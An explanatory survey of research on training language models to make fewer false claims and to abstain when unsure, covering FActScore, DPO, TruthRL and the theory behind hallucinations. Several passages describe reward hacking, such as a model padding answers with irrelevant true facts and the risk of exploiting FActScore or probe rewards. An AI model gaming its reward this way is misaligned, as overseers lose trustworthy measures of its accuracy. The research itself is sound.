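Even a change of style can affect whether answers are right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds that much of the difference between a base model and its aligned version lies in the first few words of an answer. In one example, an opening such as "To find" led the model to work through the problem step by step and get the answer right more consistently.

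A small change in how a model uses its representations can also do harm. Laubrock added 2,000 correct judgements of whether news articles were written by humans or AI to a model's fine-tuning data. Probes showed little change in how the model represented the texts. Its answers became more accurate on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it labelled human chat messages as AI and AI ones as human, because features that mark AI writing in news can mark human writing in chat.

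## Training models to make fewer false claims

After post-training, Llama 3.1 still distinguished true from false statements internally, but a model that does this may write false ones anyway. Researchers call a plausible false statement presented as fact a hallucination. Whether preference training makes hallucinations rarer depends on what the grader rewards, and training on general helpfulness ratings has had mixed results.

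Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Both results compare the finished model with the original, so they include the effect of supervised fine-tuning as well as preference-based training.

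Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the opposite in smaller models. They fine-tuned three Pythia models and Llama-7B on the preferred answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, then applied either RLHF or DPO. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, presumably in relative terms, since guessing among four or five options already scores 20 to 25%. The initial supervised fine-tuning caused most of the decline, possibly because it trained the models to imitate preferred answers that were false.

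A larger and newer model showed a similar pattern. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which originally chose the right answer to 50.0% of TruthfulQA questions. SFT lowered this to 37.1%, and DPO on ordinary preference pairs, without SFT, lowered it to 47.2%. Even SFT on factually correct answers lowered it to 39.3%.

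Preference tuning can increase false claims partly by making answers longer. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on human-written answers (SFT), then used DPO to make it better at following instructions, with the model itself as the grader. An automatic judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's 73% of the time. But the DPO model's biographies were 22% longer, and correct claims per biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6 while false ones rose from 26.8 to 35.0. The grader gave higher scores to more detailed answers, and about 70% of the extra claims were false.

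These counts come from FActScore, which Min and other researchers introduced in 2023. It uses one language model to split a text into short claims and another to check each claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Checking by hand is far slower and takes a professional fact-checker about nine minutes per biography. But the score can be misleading by itself, because a model that writes one correct sentence and stops scores 100%. We also need the numbers of correct and false claims to tell whether a model has become more accurate or merely says less.

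### Ranking biographies by accuracy

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, replaced ratings of helpfulness with automatic estimates of accuracy. Their procedure for biographies had five steps:

1. Llama-1-7B writes ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. The paper's example is a biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma that calls him a flautist born in Paris in 1951.
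2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" and "Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is Paris".
3. An automatic grader scores each claim, and the average becomes the biography's score.
4. Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs. In each pair, the biography with the higher score becomes the preferred answer, and ties are dropped.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model on all the sampled biographies, then train it on the pairs with DPO.

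They tried two graders. One, FActScore, checked claims against a reference text, so it would accept Ma's birthplace but reject the year, since he was born in 1955. The other needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of responses that gave the most common answer. If 18 of the 20 responses about Ma's birthplace were "Paris", the claim would score 0.9. If the most common answer about his birth year came up seven times, that claim would score 0.35.

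The questions had to be precise, because one like "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might split the answers between "cello" and "basketball" even if the model would always name the cello as his instrument. The method also relies on the model being reasonably well calibrated, meaning that its most consistent answers are usually right, so it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. As the paper describes it, the score depends on how well the 20 answers agree with each other, not on whether they agree with the claim, so the claim that Ma plays the flute could score highly if all 20 answers were "cello".

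Tian and colleagues tested the trained models on 59 other people. These are the average results per biography for Llama-2-7B, along with Meta's own chat version of the model, which had been through RLHF with human ratings:

| Model | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70% |
| DPO, scored against Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 90% |
| DPO, scored by self-consistency | 11.31 | 2.06 | 85% |
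| Meta's chat model | 19.03 | 6.41 | 75% |

With Wikipedia as the grader, the model made more claims than after SFT alone, but far fewer false ones. Self-consistency scoring cut the total number of claims by 23%. False claims made up about 78% of that net reduction, although they were only 30% of the SFT model's claims.

The gains were smaller on questions about medical conditions. Scoring against Wikipedia reduced false claims from 6.75 to 3.47 per answer and raised correct claims from 11.75 to 12.53. Self-consistency scoring reduced false claims to 4.80 and left the number of correct claims about the same. For Llama-1, self-consistency scoring slightly increased both false and correct claims.

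A model trained to score well on FActScore might have learned to exploit its flaws, so Tian and colleagues also hired people to count the errors in Llama-1's answers. By the human count, training with Wikipedia-based scores raised the accuracy of biographies from 58% to 85%. FActScore showed almost the same improvement, from 67% to 92%. The human checkers also worked from Wikipedia, so this test would not reveal errors in Wikipedia.

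### More correct claims without new facts

The fine-tuned model made five more correct claims per biography, but the facts it got right about the 59 people in the test must have come from its earlier training. Wikipedia was used only to rank pairs of biographies written by Llama-1, and none of its text entered the training data. These rankings could have taught the model which birth date to prefer for one of the 296 people in the training set, but they contained nothing about the people in the test.

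The model had room to improve because pretraining doesn't teach it to give only the answers most likely to be correct. Tian and colleagues give the example of a model that always answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where Yo-Yo Ma was born. It would nearly always be right, but pretraining would penalise it heavily whenever the training text gave any other response. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, some of them wrong, incurs a smaller penalty. Such a model may give Paris the highest probability and still sometimes name another city. Preference training can make those errors rarer by reweighting the answers the model already produces.

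The biographies also became less like stories, with simpler sentences, and GPT-4 judged the trained Llama-1 model less conversational than the SFT version on 77.5% of 40 questions. A paragraph of plain statements about dates and films contains more checkable claims than a paragraph of narrative, so part of the increase in correct claims may come from the new style. Plain statements can still be wrong. One of the paper's sample biographies, from the model trained on Wikipedia scores, incorrectly lists a Best Actress nomination for Greta Gerwig for *Lady Bird*, a film she directed but did not act in.

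### When the preferred answer contains unfamiliar facts

Lin and colleagues tested whether training Llama-2 7B to prefer more accurate text would work better than ranking the model's own text. They gave the model retrieved documents, which raised the accuracy of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then ran DPO with these biographies as the preferred answers and the ones it wrote without documents as the rejected answers. At test time, the model had to write without documents.

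The model's accuracy fell to 23.5%. Its biographies averaged 34.9 false claims, compared with 22.0 for the original pretrained model, and slightly fewer correct ones. When FActScore instead ranked biographies the model wrote unaided, accuracy rose to 41.6%, with an average of 15.4 correct and 20.7 false claims per biography.

The preferred answers in the failed experiment were more accurate on average, so wrong labels probably did not cause the failure. Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved facts were new to the model. Without the documents, it could not distinguish true but unfamiliar details from invented ones. It could learn from the pairs to include more details of that kind, but it had to invent them when writing about someone new.

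Work on supervised fine-tuning supports this explanation. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models learn new facts slowly from fine-tuning examples and hallucinate more as they learn them. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) propose that when a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still reduce its loss by learning the best blind guess for all of them. It would then fall back on this guess when a new question is unfamiliar.

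Kang and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions. The answers to the familiar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were always B or C. The trained model answered familiar test questions well, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. By the same logic, a model trained on detailed biographies of unfamiliar people should learn to write detailed biographies of other unfamiliar people.

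Reward models also guess when they score claims about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues built two reward models on Llama-2-7B and trained them on biographies and plot summaries. One learned from text by GPT-3.5, which has more knowledge than Llama-2-7B, and the other from text by Llama-2-7B itself. The researchers used FActScore to compute the training scores, with 2 points for each correct claim and −3 for each false one. Many unfamiliar claims in the GPT-3.5 text had high scores, and the reward model trained on it greatly overestimated the quality of answers on unfamiliar subjects. Llama-2-7B tends to be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, so most unfamiliar claims in its text had low scores, and the reward model trained on that text was more cautious.

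Reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model led to far fewer false claims than training with the generous one, and about as many true claims. The improvement came largely from leaving things out. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named a fictional town and got the sisters' names partly wrong. The model trained with the cautious reward wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine.

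### Beyond biographies

All of these experiments tested models on the kind of task they had trained on. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training models to write more accurate biographies also makes them more accurate on other tasks. They applied DPO and four other preference algorithms to the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using about 2,700 pairs of biographies per model, ranked by FActScore.

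Nearly all the algorithms made Llama-3's biographies more accurate, but its accuracy on open-ended questions about other subjects barely improved. It became worse at short factual questions and at questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). The largest drop in performance was 8.47%.

One possible explanation is that training taught the model a bad habit, such as being vague, that spread to other tasks. Another is that training hardly affected other tasks. Yuan and colleagues took text written by the trained Llama-2 model and checked, word by word, whether the original model would have ranked the same word first. Less than a third as many words had changed rank in answers to the open-ended questions as in biographies. They concluded that training had changed the model too little outside the domain it was trained on.

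The researchers suggest that ranking whole paragraphs doesn't show a model which claim was wrong, so they added about 2,000 pairs, each about a single claim that the model had to label true or false. They chose claims on which the model's answers varied between attempts. This raised performance by an average of 3.45% across the biographies and the other tasks.

Broader training data may help more. Lin and colleagues' full method used a wide range of instructions, and the model identified which ones called for facts. For those instructions, they used the model's own answers in SFT and added pairs ranked by accuracy to the usual DPO pairs. Compared with ordinary SFT and DPO, this led the 70B model to make more correct claims and fewer false ones on all three test sets. On biographies, correct claims rose from 24.6 to 25.9 and false ones fell from 35.0 to 28.5. The model followed instructions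 about as well as the ordinary model, winning 51.2% of comparisons between them. It tended to write less when the subject was obscure.

### Correcting the preference labels

Chaduvula and colleagues keep ordinary preference data but correct the pairs in which the preferred answer is the less accurate one. Their method, F-DPO, starts with a label from GPT-4o-mini that marks each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It also changes the DPO loss:

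$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\tau\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the ordinary DPO loss, so it measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. $\Delta h$ is 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one is not, and 0 otherwise. In ordinary DPO, a pair has less effect on training as $m$ grows. Chaduvula and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, so a pair with $\Delta h = 1$ keeps moving the model until $m$ is close to 100. The loss for all other pairs is the same as in ordinary DPO.

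A language model created some of the 45,000 training pairs by inserting two or three subtle errors into a correct answer. On a held-out part of the same data, F-DPO reduced the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B from 42.4% to 8.4%, while ordinary DPO reduced it only to 30.2%. Swapping the labels without changing the loss gave 28.0%, and changing the loss without swapping the labels gave 15.0%, so most of the gain came from the new loss. Ordinary DPO increased the hallucination rate of five of the seven models in the study.

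However, these rates are hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini, which had labelled the training data, also judged the results. An answer counted as hallucinated if it scored below 5 out of 10 for accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave 1 out of 10 to an answer that went along with a plan to break into a government agency's communications, because it went along with the plan, and gave 9 to a refusal. The hallucination rate therefore partly reflects whether the model refuses harmful requests. Still, the judge's scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample of answers, with a correlation of 0.8.

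The improvement also depended on the prompts. On AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 general instructions, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from only 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO. The smallest Gemma model's rate rose even on the held-out data, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

Chaduvula and colleagues didn't count claims, so we can't tell from the hallucination rates whether the models simply said less. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice test is better evidence, because a model can't improve its score by leaving out doubtful details. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on it from 50.0% to 58.5%, a gain equivalent to about 40 of the 500 questions.

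### Scoring long answers as the model learns

DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas online reinforcement learning scores new answers that the model writes during training. Developers have used online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, but the gains don't seem to extend to factual accuracy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that search results supported 44.7% of the claims in long answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

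They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. After SFT on the model's own most accurate answers, they used online reinforcement learning with this reward:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + a\log(1+F) + b\,W$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number that a Google search supports. $W$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants $a$ and $b$ weight detail and relevance. The 1 in the first denominator also discourages very short answers, since the first term is only 0.5 when an answer has one claim and it is supported, but 0.98 when it has fifty and all are supported.

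The researchers tried several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's:

| Reward for | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
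| Accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |

Rewarding accuracy and detail worked best when judged by the claims alone, but it made the answers less useful, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes in an early experiment, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. This is reward hacking, and counting both correct and false claims doesn't detect it. Tian and colleagues had avoided the problem in their medical tests by counting only relevant claims as correct, and they found that nearly every claim in their biographies was relevant.

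The version that rewarded accuracy and relevance is therefore the most convincing. It halved unsupported claims, increased supported ones by 23%, and produced answers that GPT-4o preferred slightly more often than the original model's. DPO on pairs ranked by accuracy reached almost the same share of supported claims, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. The improvement appeared on all six question sets after training on about 7,000 varied prompts, which fits the suggestion that Yuan and colleagues' training data was too narrow. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, and they used the same claim-checking method for both the reward and the final evaluation, although with different language models.

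Searching the web for evidence on every claim takes a lot of resources. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searches during training by preparing a checklist of verified facts that the base model already expresses. The reward depends on both covering these facts and avoiding errors, so a model can't score well just by saying less.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, accept that greater accuracy may mean less detail and let the user decide how much detail to give up. They used supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. They took biographies written by Mistral-7B and removed the claims in which the model had least confidence until the rest reached a target accuracy, then trained the model to write biographies for each target. When asked for complete accuracy, the original model never achieved it, while the trained model did in 23.6%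 of its biographies. When the target was 90%, only 12.6% of the trained model's biographies met it.

### Rewards from a model's internal signals

Another way to avoid searches is to compute the reward from the model's hidden states. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) did this with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, first labelled claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or hallucinated. The researchers trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's hidden states. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to choose whether to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely.

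A model trained this way might learn to get high rewards from the probes without fixing its errors. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, while having Gemini check every correction would have cost an estimated $344,000.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly by correcting answers rather than by changing how the model first writes them. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing accounted for 35 percentage points, because the model made fewer errors in the text that followed. The corrections themselves accounted for another 13 points. Without probes or corrections, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original.

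The 10% gain is modest, but it doesn't seem to come from saying less, since the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6. Training rewarded the model only for dealing with flagged claims, so the gain carried over to writing accurate answers in the first place. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, so some of the improvement could reflect its particular errors.

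Prasad and colleagues also found, as *Inside-Out* had, that hidden states held more information about accuracy than the model expressed. They had the original model write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then chose the best one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings of its responses from 1 to 10. Choosing with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the hallucinations.

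## Training models to say when they do not know

In the experiments on long answers, models often became more accurate by leaving out doubtful details. A short answer has fewer details to leave out. The model can be right, be wrong or say that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They argue that pretraining produces such errors even when the training text contains none, and that the errors then persist because of how models are usually scored. *Nature* published a revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

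### Why a base model invents birthdays

The theory starts from facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, so a model either saw it in training or has to guess. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

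The reasoning has three steps:

1. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The share of items that turn up exactly once in the sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday the model has never seen.
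2. For those people, any date the model gives is wrong 364 times out of 365.
3. Pretraining rewards the model for matching its training text. If the text states a date for such people, the model will also state a date about as often, instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

The exact result is a lower bound on the error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

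Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text. With $s = 20\%$, a billion examples and $\delta = 0$, the bound is 18.9%. With a million examples it drops to 7.7%, so "at least 20%" is a rule of thumb for very large datasets.

The term $\delta$ matters most for what later training can do. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output differs so much from its training text that $\delta$ is large and the bound no longer implies any errors. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model that gave its more likely responses too much or too little total probability could lower its loss by rescaling them. Post-training need not keep $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.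 A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

Birthdays are a special case of a more general result, that producing valid text is harder than recognising it. Suppose a base model judges a test set with equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, accepting any statement to which it gives enough probability. Its error rate when writing is then at least about twice its error rate when judging. With birthdays it has never seen, the model can only guess whether a date is right, so it misjudges half of them, and nearly every date it writes will be wrong. The rules of spelling are easy to learn, so the model rarely misjudges spelling, and the lower bound on its spelling errors when writing is close to zero.

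Consistent with the theory, models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, and most capitals appear many times in the training text. But the titles of books and articles also tend to appear several times, and models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Other errors aren't caused by missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. But reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training data, so a model should abstain when asked for one.

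### When a guess pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know".

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining still earns zero, the average score for answering is

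$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is positive only when $p > L/(1+L)$. With one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong answer, $L = 1$ and answering pays only above 50% confidence. To make it pay only above some other threshold $t$, set the penalty to $L = t/(1-t)$. These are the average scores for answering at four levels of confidence:

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
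|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score lower than a hallucination. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but over three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining.

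This explains why a developer who wants a high score might tolerate guessing. It explains less well how models come to guess, because a benchmark score is not a training reward. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much this changes the models.

One experiment tested whether scoring models by accuracy discourages a simple remedy for wrong answers. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject the remedy. When each error was penalized by one point, however, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

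Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. Without the remedy, telling GPT-5 the rule raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18. The prompt changed no weights, so the model could already abstain more selectively than it normally did. GPT-5 was still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have done better by never answering.

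### A reward with three values

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the same scoring rule in training. They mainly trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and told them in every prompt that they could answer "I don't know". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a right answer scored +1 and anything else −1. In their method, a right answer scored +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. A larger Llama model graded the answers against reference answers.

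The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. It makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a group of eight has one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers, the average reward is −0.5, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more common. If five answers are right and one is wrong, the average is +0.5 and abstaining becomes less common. In general, training favours "I don't know" when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, so the 50% threshold applies here to the model's own attempts at each question.

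When the reward has only two values, a wrong answer and an abstention always earn the same reward. If a group contains only these responses, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. If the group also contains a right answer, wrong answers and abstentions both become less likely. Training therefore makes abstention less likely on some questions and more likely on none, and in the experiment the abstention rate soon fell to nearly zero.

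The researchers trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents. The table shows Llama's average results with documents, as percentages of all questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| SFT on correct answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
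| RLHF | 42.9 | 49.6 | 7.5 |
| Reward with two values | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Reward with three values | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points, or about 61%. But accuracy also fell by 7.8 points, and the model left more than a third of the questions unanswered.

If the model trained with two values had declined 36.7% of questions at random, it would have removed only 17.5 percentage points of wrong answers and lost about 19 points of right ones. It actually removed nearly four wrong answers for every right one it lost, so it had some ability to identify the questions it would get wrong. On these figures, abstaining is worthwhile for users if a wrong answer does them more than about 27% as much harm as a right answer does good.

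The loss of right answers is larger on hard questions. On MuSiQue, which has multi-step questions, right answers fell from 26.1% with the two-valued reward to 15.0%, and the model left 69.1% of the questions unanswered. When Llama answered from memory, it left almost half of all questions unanswered, but its accuracy was close to the untrained model's (31.0% against 32.1%), and its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%.

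Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, $a$. Answering has the higher expected reward when $2p - 1 > a$, where $p$ is the probability of answering correctly, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG, as the reward increased, the share of unanswered questions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and 33.7%, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and 15.8%. They conclude that a reward of zero gives the best balance, but their main measure, right answers minus wrong ones, also gives abstentions zero. If an abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with the reward of 0.5 would score highest, by about two points.

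The grader mattered as much as the reward. When the researchers replaced the language model grader with a simple rule for checking answers, the trained model abstained on the vast majority of questions. Its scores imply that it got 3.6% wrong and essentially none right. Such a rule can mark a right answer wrong because of how it is worded, and if answering nearly always loses a point, the model scores best by abstaining.

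The trained model also abstained on new material, but not excessively. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it declined only 2.7% of the problems, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. Wei and colleagues compared it with a model trained by R-Tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, trained the model to answer "I don't know". That model declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems and solved 2.4%. It had learned by imitation to say "I don't know", but not when to say it outside the training domain.

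Larger models benefited less. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average share of wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while accuracy stayed at about 51%.

### What preference data would have to show

TruthRL's reward used a grader with the reference answers, which could recognise every kind of response without human ratings. The researchers chose how far apart to score each kind. Preference data has to convey both the differences between kinds of response and the size of the gaps in their value through comparisons.

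OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that this ranking is vague. It doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, which determines how confident a model should be before it answers. In a reward model, these differences come from how consistently raters choose one kind of answer over another.

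The Bradley–Terry formula shows how. Suppose raters prefer a right answer to an abstention 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. If they also prefer an abstention to a wrong answer 95% of the time, the two distances are equal and the threshold is 50%. But if some raters miss the error and the abstention wins only 73% of the time, the second distance shrinks to 0.99. Answering then pays whenever the chance of being right exceeds $0.99/(2.94+0.99)$, or about 25%. If a confident wrong answer beats "I don't know" more than half the time, abstaining never pays. (These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the model can't tell which of its answers are wrong, only how often answers of that kind are.)

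Preference training can teach abstention, but only if the data includes abstentions and the raters can recognise errors. The RLHF model in the table above abstained about as often as the untrained one, perhaps because its reward put little value on abstaining. A single baseline isn't enough to conclude that human feedback generally has little effect on abstention rates.

Wei and colleagues also tried DPO on pairs built from the reference answers. If none of the 256 sampled answers to a question was right, they marked "I don't know" as preferred over a wrong answer. For all other questions, they marked a right answer as preferred over a wrong one. One round of DPO left 51.1% of answers wrong, hardly better than no training. Three rounds, each with new pairs, reduced this to 31.7%, with accuracy about the same as with the three-valued reward. A fourth round raised the share of wrong answers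 to 42.8%.

Preference training therefore still helped, but it worked less well and less consistently than scoring fresh answers during training. The choice of pairs may partly explain this. If the model got a question right even once in 256 attempts, the question counted as known and its pair trained the model to answer, whereas the three-valued reward would have favoured abstaining. The pairs also never compared an abstention with a correct answer, so they did not directly train the model against abstaining too often.

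### Calibration before and after post-training

A model can also give an answer and say how likely it is to be right. This is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compares the probabilities the model gave to options A to D on multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint this well-known comparison. It covers one model and one kind of question, and it concerns the probabilities behind the answers, which users don't normally see.

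Strong training can make a model look almost certain under the reweighting formula, as in the example about muscle and fat, even when it rewards right answers. Suppose a group of questions look alike to the model, and option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%. A calibrated base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer 0, A earns 0.2 points more on average. With $\tau = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2} \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability to about 92%, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

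Some losses of calibration are harmless. The $\delta$ in the birthday bound also measures calibration, by comparing the model's probabilities with the training text. A model that says "I don't know" where the text would have stated a date is badly calibrated by this measure but more truthful. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Users need the model's stated confidence, or its decision to answer, to match its chance of being right.

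Several recent methods reward accurate confidence directly. Wei and colleagues compare the rewards of three of them. In each formula, $k$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $c$ is the confidence that the model states, from 0 to 1:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SaySelf (2024) | $1 - 2(k-c)^2$ |
| RLCR (2025) | $k - (k-c)^2$ |
| Rewarding Doubt (2026) | $k\log c + (1-k)\log(1-c)$ |

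All three are highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. For RLCR, if that chance is $p$, the average reward works out as

$$p - \big[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\big] = 2pc - c^2$$

which peaks at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The other two formulas lack this second property. SaySelf's formula gives its highest reward, 1, both to a right answer with full confidence and to a wrong answer with zero confidence. Rewarding Doubt's formula gives both answers 0, which is its highest reward. Taken alone, either formula would let a model earn the highest reward by giving an answer it knew to be false and stating zero confidence in it. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

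These methods train the model to answer every question, however low its confidence, so a user who ignores the stated confidence will still accept false answers. But users can choose their own threshold for trusting an answer, rather than depend on the one built into a model trained to abstain. Open rubrics offer a compromise in which the prompt includes the threshold and the model decides whether to answer.

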